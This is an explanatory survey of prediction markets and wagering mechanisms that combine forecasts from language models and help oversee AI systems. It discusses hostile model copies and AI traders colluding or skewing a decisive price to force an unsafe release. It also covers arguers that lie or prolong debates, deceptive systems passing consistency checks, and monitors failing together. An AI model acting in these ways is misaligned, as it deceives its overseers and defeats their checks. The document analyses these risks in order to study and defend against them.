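Other designs combine predictions. Adrian Barbu and Nathan Lay built artificial prediction markets in which the traders are classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. A classifier can specialise by betting only on certain examples. Amos Storkey showed in 2011 that the traders' attitudes to risk determine how the market averages their beliefs. Two equally rich Kelly bettors with beliefs of 90% and 50% produce a price of 70 cents. If their aversion to risk is instead equal and does not change with wealth, the market averages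 the logarithms of their odds, and the price is 75 cents.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, who designed the market for unverifiable claims, wrote about these architectures in 2025. They proposed dividing the state of the world into separate goods. Subagents could then specialise in changing one part of it and work in parallel, instead of buying control of everything at once. They also suggested ways to use such markets with language models.

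### Ten copies of one language model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market whose traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model with 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one correct answer and one wrong one. The copies traded in random order for three rounds per question, with an LMSR market maker setting the prices. Each copy started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions.

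The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, while one copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. Two other runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%. So the market of ten copies was probably about as accurate as one copy.

The reason is that the copies made the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues marked each copy right or wrong on every question and found an average correlation of 0.70 between the errors of two copies. If N forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, their average error varies as much as the average of

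N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, this is about 1.4. It can't exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.4, however many copies there are. In practice, accuracy with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies was 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6%.

Copies of a model can make correlated errors even though each copy generates its answers independently. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 70 easy questions and 10% of the time on 30 hard ones. One copy scores 69.5% on average, and the correlation between the errors of two copies is about 0.72. A majority vote of a thousand copies would get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, for a score of 70%. The vote removes random errors, but most of the errors are on hard questions, which the model usually gets wrong. The regret bound for Kelly markets doesn't help either, because the best of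 ten copies is barely different from the others.

The experiment is also not a clean test of the theory, because the copies didn't choose their own bets. Each copy stated an answer and its confidence in it. If the confidence was higher than the answer's price, a program spent a fraction of the copy's wealth equal to the difference, up to 95%. Suppose every copy has $100 and is 95% confident in the same answer, whose price starts at 50 cents. The first copy spends $45 and moves the price to 68 cents, and the second spends about $27 and moves it to 76 cents. Copies usually claimed 90% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right, so their bets gave little information about which answers were doubtful. Better bets might improve the prices somewhat, but they couldn't add knowledge that none of the copies had.

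### Preference training and mixed families

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a late stage of training that uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the preferred one. To isolate its effect, they compared models before and after this stage. The table shows each model's accuracy and the correlation between its copies.

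| | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after DPO | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton model, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model shows the largest increase, but it is the weakest evidence because it did little better than guessing before DPO, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. The two Tulu models are more convincing, and they suggest that the effect does not depend on model size, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

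Preference training doesn't necessarily make a group of models less accurate. A high correlation between copies of one model largely means that it answers each question consistently. The larger Tulu model became more consistent and also gained 10 points of accuracy. The harm comes from treating the copies as independent, since a thousand confident traders that are copies of one model may provide little more information than a single trader.

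A model's *temperature* (the randomness in how it picks words) has a similar effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with almost no loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy fell to 61.9%. Disagreement is useful only if it comes from different knowledge or ways of reasoning, which random noise doesn't provide.

Assigning the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, was more promising. It lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, and market accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, though this increase was well within the margin of error. Using different models worked slightly better. Across four families of similar size (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to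 about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more forecasters with the same correlation cannot raise that figure above 2.5.

### Markets and debate with hostile members

Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate, in which the copies read each other's answers and reasoning before answering again. In some groups, they told some of the copies to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it.

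| Honest and hostile copies | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when at least half of the copies were honest, probably because a written argument can correct a mistake by giving reasons, which a price doesn't include. When most copies were hostile, their arguments spread and debate did no better than a coin toss. The market was less affected because its price formula makes it increasingly expensive to push a price towards certainty, and copies that keep betting against the truth lose money. A single honest copy (70.2%) still did better than the market in all four groups, so the market's advantage matters only to someone who doesn't know which copies to trust.

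The market did much better when a program cancelled the hostile copies' bets whenever the true answer already cost more than 65 cents. With two honest copies and eight hostile ones, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues imposed this rule themselves, but they describe it as attackers deterring themselves, since betting against a strong consensus is a bad investment. The rule is a reasonable model of an attacker who wants to make money, but one who wants the price to be wrong would have no reason to stop. The researchers consider the improvement an upper bound because the copies were so overconfident.

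### Models that choose their own weights

Pooling can help more when the members have different information or skills. The right weight for each member then depends on the question, and a trader's total wealth is only a crude guide to it. For example, a medical model may deserve most of the weight on a question about drugs and none on a question about physics.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let each model set its own weight. For every question, a model reports a probability for each possible answer and a wager w. The combined forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by their wagers. Once the answer is known, the model receives

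w(s − b − cw),

where s is the score of its own forecast under a proper scoring rule, b is a baseline calculated from the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a positive constant.

The model can't affect b, so whatever it wagers, it maximises its expected payment by reporting its true belief. If it expects to beat the baseline by A, its expected payment is wA − cw². This is largest when w = A/(2c), so the best wager is proportional to the expected advantage. With c = 0.5, a model that expects to beat the others by 0.2 should wager 0.2, which earns it 0.02 on average. If it wagers 0.4, its expected payment is zero. A model that expects to do worse than the baseline should wager zero, which removes it from the average. Without the cw term, a model that expected any advantage would wager as much as the rules allowed, and the wagers would not show how large the advantage was.

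If the baseline is the average of the other models' scores, a model can sometimes profit without knowing anything about the question. Suppose two other models with equal wagers forecast 20% and 80%. Their average squared error is 0.34 whichever way the question resolves. A third model can report 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25, and be certain to profit on a small wager. Using the score of the average forecast, here 50%, as the baseline removes this free profit, but a model can then sometimes earn more because a rival's forecast has improved. With either baseline, the operator may lose money, up to a limit that depends on c but not on the number of models.

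In the experiments, a small network read each model's internal state and learned from past payments how much to wager, while the model stayed fixed. The pool contained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. Luo and colleagues compared the wagers with a plain average and with weights from a central system that could read all the models' internal states. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average of the others' scores as the baseline.

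| | Best single model | Plain average | Wagers | Central weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 79.8 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.4 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

Combining the models through wagers worked better than plain averaging on all three tests and nearly as well as the central system, without requiring any model to reveal its internal state. It beat the best single model only on the medical exams. On the other two tests, someone who already knew which model was strongest would have done slightly better by using it alone.

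The gains were much larger when the models had different information. In one test, four copies of the same medical model answered questions about research papers, and only one randomly chosen copy could read the relevant abstract. Accuracy was 71.7% with the plain average and 87.0% with wagers, close to the 87.6% for a copy that always had the abstract. Pooling identical models can therefore be worthwhile if they have read different things, unlike the copies in the TruthfulQA market.

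A model's confidence is not a reliable substitute for a learned wager when weighting forecasts. Luo and colleagues built a set of forecasting questions in which evidence often makes the right forecast less certain. A model without the evidence may forecast 95% when the informed forecast is 60%. On these questions, weighting the models by confidence produced worse forecasts than a plain average, while the wagers always gave the informed model the largest weight.

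However, the wagers did less well in large pools. The next table shows how far the combined forecasts were from the correct probabilities, measured by relative entropy, when only one copy had the evidence.

| | Plain average | Wagers | Central weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 copies | 0.256 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 12 copies | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.018 |

A likely reason is that the network's output formula never produces a wager of exactly zero, so each of the eleven uninformed copies keeps a little weight, and these weights add up.

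The experiments also do not test the claim about honesty. The models' forecasts came straight from their fixed internal probabilities, so no model could misreport. The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy assumes that each model maximizes only its own expected payment. This assumption could fail if two models with the same owner coordinated their reports, or if a model whose goals favor a certain forecast accepted a loss to produce it.

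### Forecasts by frontier models

Stronger models also tend to agree with each other. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models from different companies to predict all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. The models could search the web and received the same background files. All six picked the same result in 76% of matches. On average, they were right in 63.9% of matches. A majority vote was right in 65.4%, one match more than always picking the bookmaker's favourite (64.4%).

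Some of this agreement reflects a shared bias. Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, but 27 matches were level after 90 minutes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that every model makes. But models can also agree without sharing a bias. If the favourite has a 60% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who has to name one result will pick the favourite and be wrong 40% of the time. Two perfect forecasters would then make the same errors. The formula for correlated errors would count them as one forecaster, even though neither could improve. For uncertain events, comparing the models' probabilities is therefore better than comparing their picks, but Wang and colleagues collected only picks.

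Forecasting tournaments do use probabilities, and they show that a team's accuracy depends heavily on which models are in the pool. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 programs trailed by 12.08 points, so adding hundreds of weaker programs erased most of the progress that the best ones had made in a year.

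Wealth is meant to solve this problem. If the 274 programs were Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth, the market's total log loss could exceed that of the best program by at most ln 274, or about 5.6. Over 300 questions, that is less than 0.02 per question. A plain average has no such guarantee, because it never gives less weight to programs that predict badly. However, the market would need time to shift wealth to the better programs, and a team of the ten best might still beat it, since the bound compares the market only with single programs.

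Wilson also found that four of the ten professionals each outscored every program. A mixed market of people and programs would therefore start with several strong traders of different kinds. Its designer would have to decide how to divide the starting wealth. If every account received the same amount, a developer could gain influence by entering fifty copies of one program. If each family of models instead received a fixed amount to share among its copies, extra copies would not increase the family's weight, and its regret bound would not get worse as other developers added copies of their own models.

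## Using markets to oversee AI systems

A betting market rewards accuracy only if something eventually settles the bets. But people most need help overseeing AI systems on questions they can't check themselves, such as whether a long program written by an AI contains a hidden flaw. If nobody ever finds out, traders gain nothing by being right. If a reviewer's verdict settles the bets, traders gain by predicting the verdict, even when it is wrong. Suppose the program is flawed but the reviewer has a 90% chance of approving it. A share in "the program is safe" that pays $1 on approval is then worth 90 cents, and a trader who knows about the flaw loses money on average by selling it for less.

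### Predicting a person's final judgement

One response is to improve the judgement before it settles anything. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to do this in *AI safety via market making*. It trains two models, a predictor and an arguer. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure has four steps:

1. The predictor gives a probability that the person will answer yes at the end.
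2. The arguer sees this prediction and writes whatever argument will move it furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final answer.

Training penalises the predictor at every step for how far its prediction is from the person's final answer, and rewards the arguer for how far each argument moves the prediction. The developers then throw away the arguer and use the predictor to answer questions.

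Suppose the predictor starts at 70% for "the program is safe". The arguer points out an input that one function never checks, and the prediction falls to 20%. The arguer then shows that another function checks the same input, and the prediction rises to 85%. If no further argument changes the prediction, a well-trained predictor should have started at about 85%.

The predictor acts as a market maker, and the arguer as a trader who can change what the shares are worth. If "yes" costs 50 cents, a trader can spend $1 on it, raise the true probability to 80% with an argument, and expect a profit of 60 cents. Buying "no" and lowering the probability to 20% would yield the same expected profit. The price is stable only when no argument would make such a trade profitable. In the intended equilibrium, the predictor therefore reports what the person would believe after hearing every argument that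 could change their mind. Hubinger considers this better than the equilibrium of debate, where the judge hears only the two most convincing positions.

Both models must be *myopic*, meaning that each optimizes only its score on the current step. Suppose the arguer has one argument that moves the prediction up by 40 points and another that moves it back down. It is rewarded for 80 points of movement if it presents them one after the other, but for none if it presents them together. An arguer that plans ahead will therefore drag out the process. Hubinger argues that developers could more easily detect whether a model plans across steps at all than how far ahead it plans. The predictor would help them check for such planning, including in itself.

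The arguer may also lie. To discourage this, later versions of it can question a saved copy of the version that made a claim, inspect that copy's internal workings, and earn a reward for exposing any lie. This works only on lies that a later argument can expose. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might convince a person more than any true one, even after the person has heard every rebuttal.

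### Hard questions and unstable predictions

Commenters on the proposal doubted that market making could handle questions as hard as debate can. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the person can add only two at a time. In a debate, an honest debater can point to the half of the list where the opponent's subtotal is wrong, then do the same within that half, and reach a single number in about ten steps. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a subtotal, so the arguments must cover the whole list.

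Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves of a list. If the predictor is right about short lists, the person can check each longer list with one addition. But such citations can be circular. A predictor that wrongly believes 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2 can cite each belief to support the other. Arithmetic avoids this if every claim rests on simpler ones, but the claims involved in a policy question may have no agreed order from simple to complex.

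It is also unclear whether the predictions would settle. In one commenter's example, the question is how many coins in a very large set landed heads. The person can look at one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the predictor always gave the true total, the arguer would earn nothing. If the arguer reveals one random coin per round, it moves the estimate by half a head every time, so it earns more by keeping the predictor from ever reaching the truth. Hubinger answered that such an arguer takes into account how the predictor adapts to its policy, and that the right kind of myopia would rule this out, but he said it was unknown whether his methods could produce that kind of myopia.

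Another commenter asked what the predictor would output for a question that takes people far longer to settle than anything in its training. The commenter's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger said the answer depends on how neural networks generalise, and that training of this kind might well produce a deceptive model. He presented the proposal as a good target for training, and the problem of reaching that target as still open.

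Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version on 16 language models, without training them or using a human judge. The same model played both roles, giving up to ten judgements in response to its own counterarguments, and the researchers compared its last judgement with its first. The Qwen models' accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each of five tests of factual, moral and everyday reasoning. The GPT and Llama models gained about 1 or 2 points on most tests, gained more on TruthfulQA, and lost about 1 point on questions of justice. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

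For at least some models, the gains probably don't come just from revising their answers. When Begin and colleagues had a single Llama model revise its own answers for three rounds, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. But the experiment provides little evidence about oversight, because the judge was as capable as the arguer, every question had a known answer, and the models had no reason to deceive. The stopping rule was also loose. It treated three predictions within 20 points of each other as stable, so a model could go from 41% to 50% to 60%, changing its answer from no to yes, and still count as settled.

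### Settling bets without an outcome

Another approach is to pay forecasters according to what later forecasters say. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed such a market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters report one at a time, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. The market pays each earlier forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, as measured by the expected log score under the last forecast. The final few instead receive a flat fee because they are too close to the end to be scored fairly.

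Suppose the previous forecast was 50%, a forecaster then says 70%, and the last forecast is 80%. The forecaster who said 70% earns 0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.167. Saying 80% would have earned the maximum, 0.193. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and also has some private information, so an honest forecaster has reason to expect the last forecast to be close to the truth.

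Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the forecasters are rational, start from the same prior, and have information that is independent given the truth. The last assumption is doubtful for AI models trained on similar data, because they make many of the same mistakes. Forecasters can also earn more by colluding than by being honest. If the market starts at 50% and honest forecasts would end at 80%, honest forecasters earn 0.193 between them, but they would earn 0.637 if they all agreed to say 99% whatever they know.

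There is little experience with such markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market turned out to be right about 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets, so their accuracy is no evidence that people would be as honest if they knew that only the final prices would determine their payoffs.

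*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes markets that settle bets using evidence that the traders submit. In the main example, traders bet on which of several AI models is best at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. After a set number of questions, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more of them correctly. If model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 60, one setting of the formula for these odds gives A an 88% chance of winning.

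The random choice limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence. With this setting, replacing a question that A and B both get right or both get wrong with one that A alone gets right changes A's chance by only about a percentage point. Hossain and colleagues prove that submitting all one's evidence and betting on one's true belief is always within a small margin of the best strategy. Their proof assumes that traders select evidence but don't fabricate it. To catch fabrication, the paper proposes an AI judge whose decisions traders can dispute by putting up money. The market can then be no more reliable than the judge and the dispute process.

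### AI panels that settle markets

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) measured how reliable AI judges are on 1,189 questions with known outcomes. The questions came from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, and closed after May 2025. Three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same web sources for each question and decided whether the event had happened.

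Each of the three models was right 81% to 82% of the time on its own. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Three equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 91% by majority vote, but these three often made mistakes on the same questions. Agreement among them was still a useful signal, as the table shows.

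| | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All three agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota therefore suggests settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people. People would then handle 53% of the questions, and about 12 of the automatically settled answers would be wrong. The confidence threshold was the median confidence on these same questions, so results on a new set might be somewhat worse.

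When the models read each other's reasoning before voting again, accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota blames persuasive, wrong arguments, but reading the arguments turned 45 right answers wrong and 43 wrong answers right, a net loss of only two. When the models agreed in the first round of the debate runs, before seeing any arguments, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% when they agreed in the independent runs. Something else about the debate runs, perhaps the prompts, must have caused most of the drop.

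A panel can agree and still be wrong. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It did, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models took the lack of confirmation to mean no. If a panel makes this mistake regularly, a trader can profit by selling shares in true claims that are poorly documented, which would move the market price toward the panel's wrong answer.

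Larger models would probably do better. But Kalshi picks questions that its staff can settle from public sources, so even a perfect score would not show that a panel can judge whether an AI's research or code is sound.

### Arbitrage as a test that needs no answer key

The Dutch book argument provides a way to test forecasters without knowing any outcomes. If a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other, someone could make a sure profit by betting against them, and the size of that profit measures the contradiction. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency checks for AI systems and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed simple ones, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%.

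In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) score all such checks on one scale, the largest profit a trader could guarantee if the forecasts were the prices of an LMSR market maker with b = $1. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader moves both prices to 50 cents. The trader loses 18.2 cents on the party that wins and gains 22.3 cents on the one that loses, making 4.1 cents either way.

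For a claim with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the sure profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, this measure is 1 cent, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 99% and 11% also add up to 110%, but the measure is 5.7 cents. It is stricter near certainty, where a gap of a few points can mean that one forecast is wrong by a large factor.

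"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" applied ten kinds of check to forecasters built on 2024 models. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks (the chances of P and not-P should add up to 1) and 56% of the checks that only reworded a question. Consistent forecasters tended to be accurate. On the same questions, the correlation between inconsistency and squared error was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities (the chance of P, times the chance of Q given P, should equal the chance of both). For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on these questions and −0.36 on questions made from news articles, so some checks are much more informative than others. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

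Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model several related questions, treats its answers as market prices, and reports the consistent forecasts that a trader would move those prices to. These forecasts did better on the consistency checks the program used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate about real outcomes.

In theory, consistent prices need not be accurate. Prices that obey the probability axioms are safe from a Dutch book even if they give 99% to a falsehood and set every other price to match. A forecaster that gives every statement 50% passes the negation and rewording checks. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, so the checks can catch careless or badly coordinated answers, but a capable, deceptive system could pass them by keeping its answers consistent. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such checks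 might learn to pass them without becoming more accurate.

### One decisive false price

Even a market with reliable resolution can fail when a single price matters a great deal. Suppose a company will release an AI system if the price of "this system is safe" reaches 50 cents. One trader in a market of Kelly bettors has forecast honestly for years and owns half the money. The other traders put the chance that the system is safe at 1%. The trader wants the release, so it bets as though the chance were 99%, which raises the price to 50 cents. When the system turns out to be unsafe, the trader's share of the wealth falls from 50% to 1%, but the company has already released the system.

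The regret bound hardly helps, because it limits the total inaccuracy of the prices but not the harm done by relying on them. The market's log loss on this question is 0.69 and an honest trader's is 0.01, so the regret is 0.68. A market that started with 1,000 equally rich traders can have a total regret of up to 6.9, which is enough for ten such errors. If each error does $1 billion of damage, the bound allows $10 billion of damage, even though the average regret over a million questions would be below 0.00001.

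A bounded loss for the market maker doesn't limit the harm either. In an LMSR market with b = 100, a trader who pushes the price of a false claim from 1 cent to 99 cents loses about $460. Raising that loss to $1 billion would require a b of about $218 million, and the operator would then risk losing $151 million on this one question, even if the price started at 50 cents.

A designer can instead limit each trader's weight. If no trader can have more than 1% of the weight, the dishonest trader in the example can raise the price only from 1 cent to about 2 cents. But the limit discards much of the information about accuracy that wealth provides, and it doesn't stop a hundred traders acting together. It is safer not to let a high price alone trigger an irreversible decision.

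The *malign prior* argument, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano made about Solomonoff's method in 2016, concerns traders that nobody deliberately put into the market. The universal mixture includes programs that simulate entire worlds, and some of those worlds may contain intelligent beings who realise that someone is using such a mixture to make decisions. They could make their program predict accurately until an important moment, then give a false forecast that benefits them. If their program is 20 bits shorter than one that keeps predicting accurately, it starts with about a million times as much weight. As long as the two programs make identical forecasts, their wealth stays in the same ratio, so past data cannot correct the imbalance.

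One reply is that simulating a world takes too long, so a market limited to efficient programs would exclude these traders. This weakens the original argument, which is also very speculative about what short programs contain. But the reply doesn't help if the traders are capable AI models with their own goals. Such a model can recognise an important question without simulating a world, and its record before that question can be as good as an honest trader's.

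### Forecasts that change what they predict

Scoring rules that reward honesty can also reward harmful forecasts when people act on them. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, but a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because depositors panic. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first has an expected log loss of 0.325 and the second 0.056. A forecaster that minimises its loss and can see its own influence will therefore forecast 99% and cause the panic.

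Hubinger notes that this can happen to the predictor in market making, since its output can affect whether it is right. He proposes training it to predict what would happen if nobody acted on its forecast, and checking that it does so. Developers could score only the forecasts they keep hidden. This removes the reward for causing a panic, but a forecast may be wrong once people read it. This method also requires hiding some forecasts people would have liked to use, much as decision markets require taking some actions at random.

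### Collusion and manipulation

Groups of AI traders might also learn to cooperate against the people who run the market. Economists usually say that cartels last because their members threaten to punish anyone who breaks the agreement, so an overseer might search the traders' reasoning for such threats. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports such a search on language models trading in a simulated market. In 382,700 notes and reasoning traces from traders without instructions to collude, the word "punish" appeared 48 times, always about how the market would respond. This is reassuring about explicit threats, but traders might still learn to hold back from competing without writing down why, so overseers would also need to study the trades.

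Manipulation by a single trader may do less harm than it seems. Hanson argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because the money it loses attracts informed traders. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and a manipulator pushes its price from 20 to 60 cents in an LMSR market with b = 100. Someone who knows the true chance can expect to make about $33 by pushing the price back to 20. Without the manipulator, that person would have nothing to gain by trading. If traders expect manipulation, more of them will find information worth gathering.

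The argument requires informed traders who have enough money, enough time before the decision, and no wish for the false price to remain. These conditions usually hold in a busy election market, but they are much less likely to hold for a technical question about an AI system if the only traders able to answer it are copies of that system.

### Competition among differently misaligned systems

A person might benefit from making AI systems compete even if every available system has somewhat wrong goals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that this can work when the errors in the systems' goals cancel out. In their example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Each system's goal is both for the patient to get well and for the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a system and the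 doctor prescribes exactly one drug, the average of the systems' goals is the patient's health plus a constant.

The general assumption is that some weighted average of the systems' utility functions, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights can't be negative. In the simplest version of the model, each provider commits to how its system will behave, and the user picks the system that serves them best. In every equilibrium, the user provably does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system, or at most 0.1 worse if ε = 0.05.

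The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the user does worse than this. Any provider could then win the user by switching to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned system. In equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so each does at least as well under the current outcome as it would under the aligned one. The current outcome therefore also meets the weighted average of their goals at least as well as the aligned one would. But that average nearly equals the user's own goals, so the user can't be much worse off than under the aligned outcome, which contradicts the assumption.

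Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by giving a language model 100 differently worded instructions for judging moral scenarios and for rating films. Measured against the target, the best weighted average of the 100 had about half the squared error of the best single version on the moral scenarios and about a quarter on the films, while a plain average did poorly. The target for the moral scenarios was another instruction to the same model, so only the films involved real human preferences.

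They also show that a plain average is enough if each system's goals equal the user's plus independent random errors. For ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world, ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence, their formula requires about 2,000 independently misaligned systems. But only a handful of companies build leading models, and their models share many faults. If the goals of all these models include getting people to use AI more than is good for them, every weighted average of those goals will too, and competition will not remove that bias.

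The theorem also assumes that providers don't collude, that they reach an equilibrium (which can be very hard to compute), and that the user can work out which system serves them best. The last assumption already includes much of what oversight is supposed to achieve. The theorem covers only one user, but *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. Every user can still get the full benefit if providers can tailor their systems to each user, but this guarantee can fail if everyone must use the same versions. The paper gives an example of such a failure, with an equilibrium in which the systems are of no real use.

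### Agent economies as a safety measure

Some researchers at Google DeepMind think very general AI abilities may first appear in networks of specialised agents that trade services with each other. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose keeping such agents in a controlled market. The market's rules would be the main defence, supplemented by safety checks on each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and people would check their code, payments and messages before these affected the real world.

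*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that a market completely sealed off from the human economy has no value to people, so some connection must remain. Agents can also make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to oversee in real time. People could check a few important actions, but rules set in advance would have to govern the rest.

Tomašev and colleagues say their layers would be robust enough if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. Suppose each of four layers misses one harmful action in ten. If the misses are independent, one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one harmful action in 100 is of a kind that defeats every layer, perhaps because the same AI model runs the monitoring and judges disputes in the market, at least 100 times as many get through.
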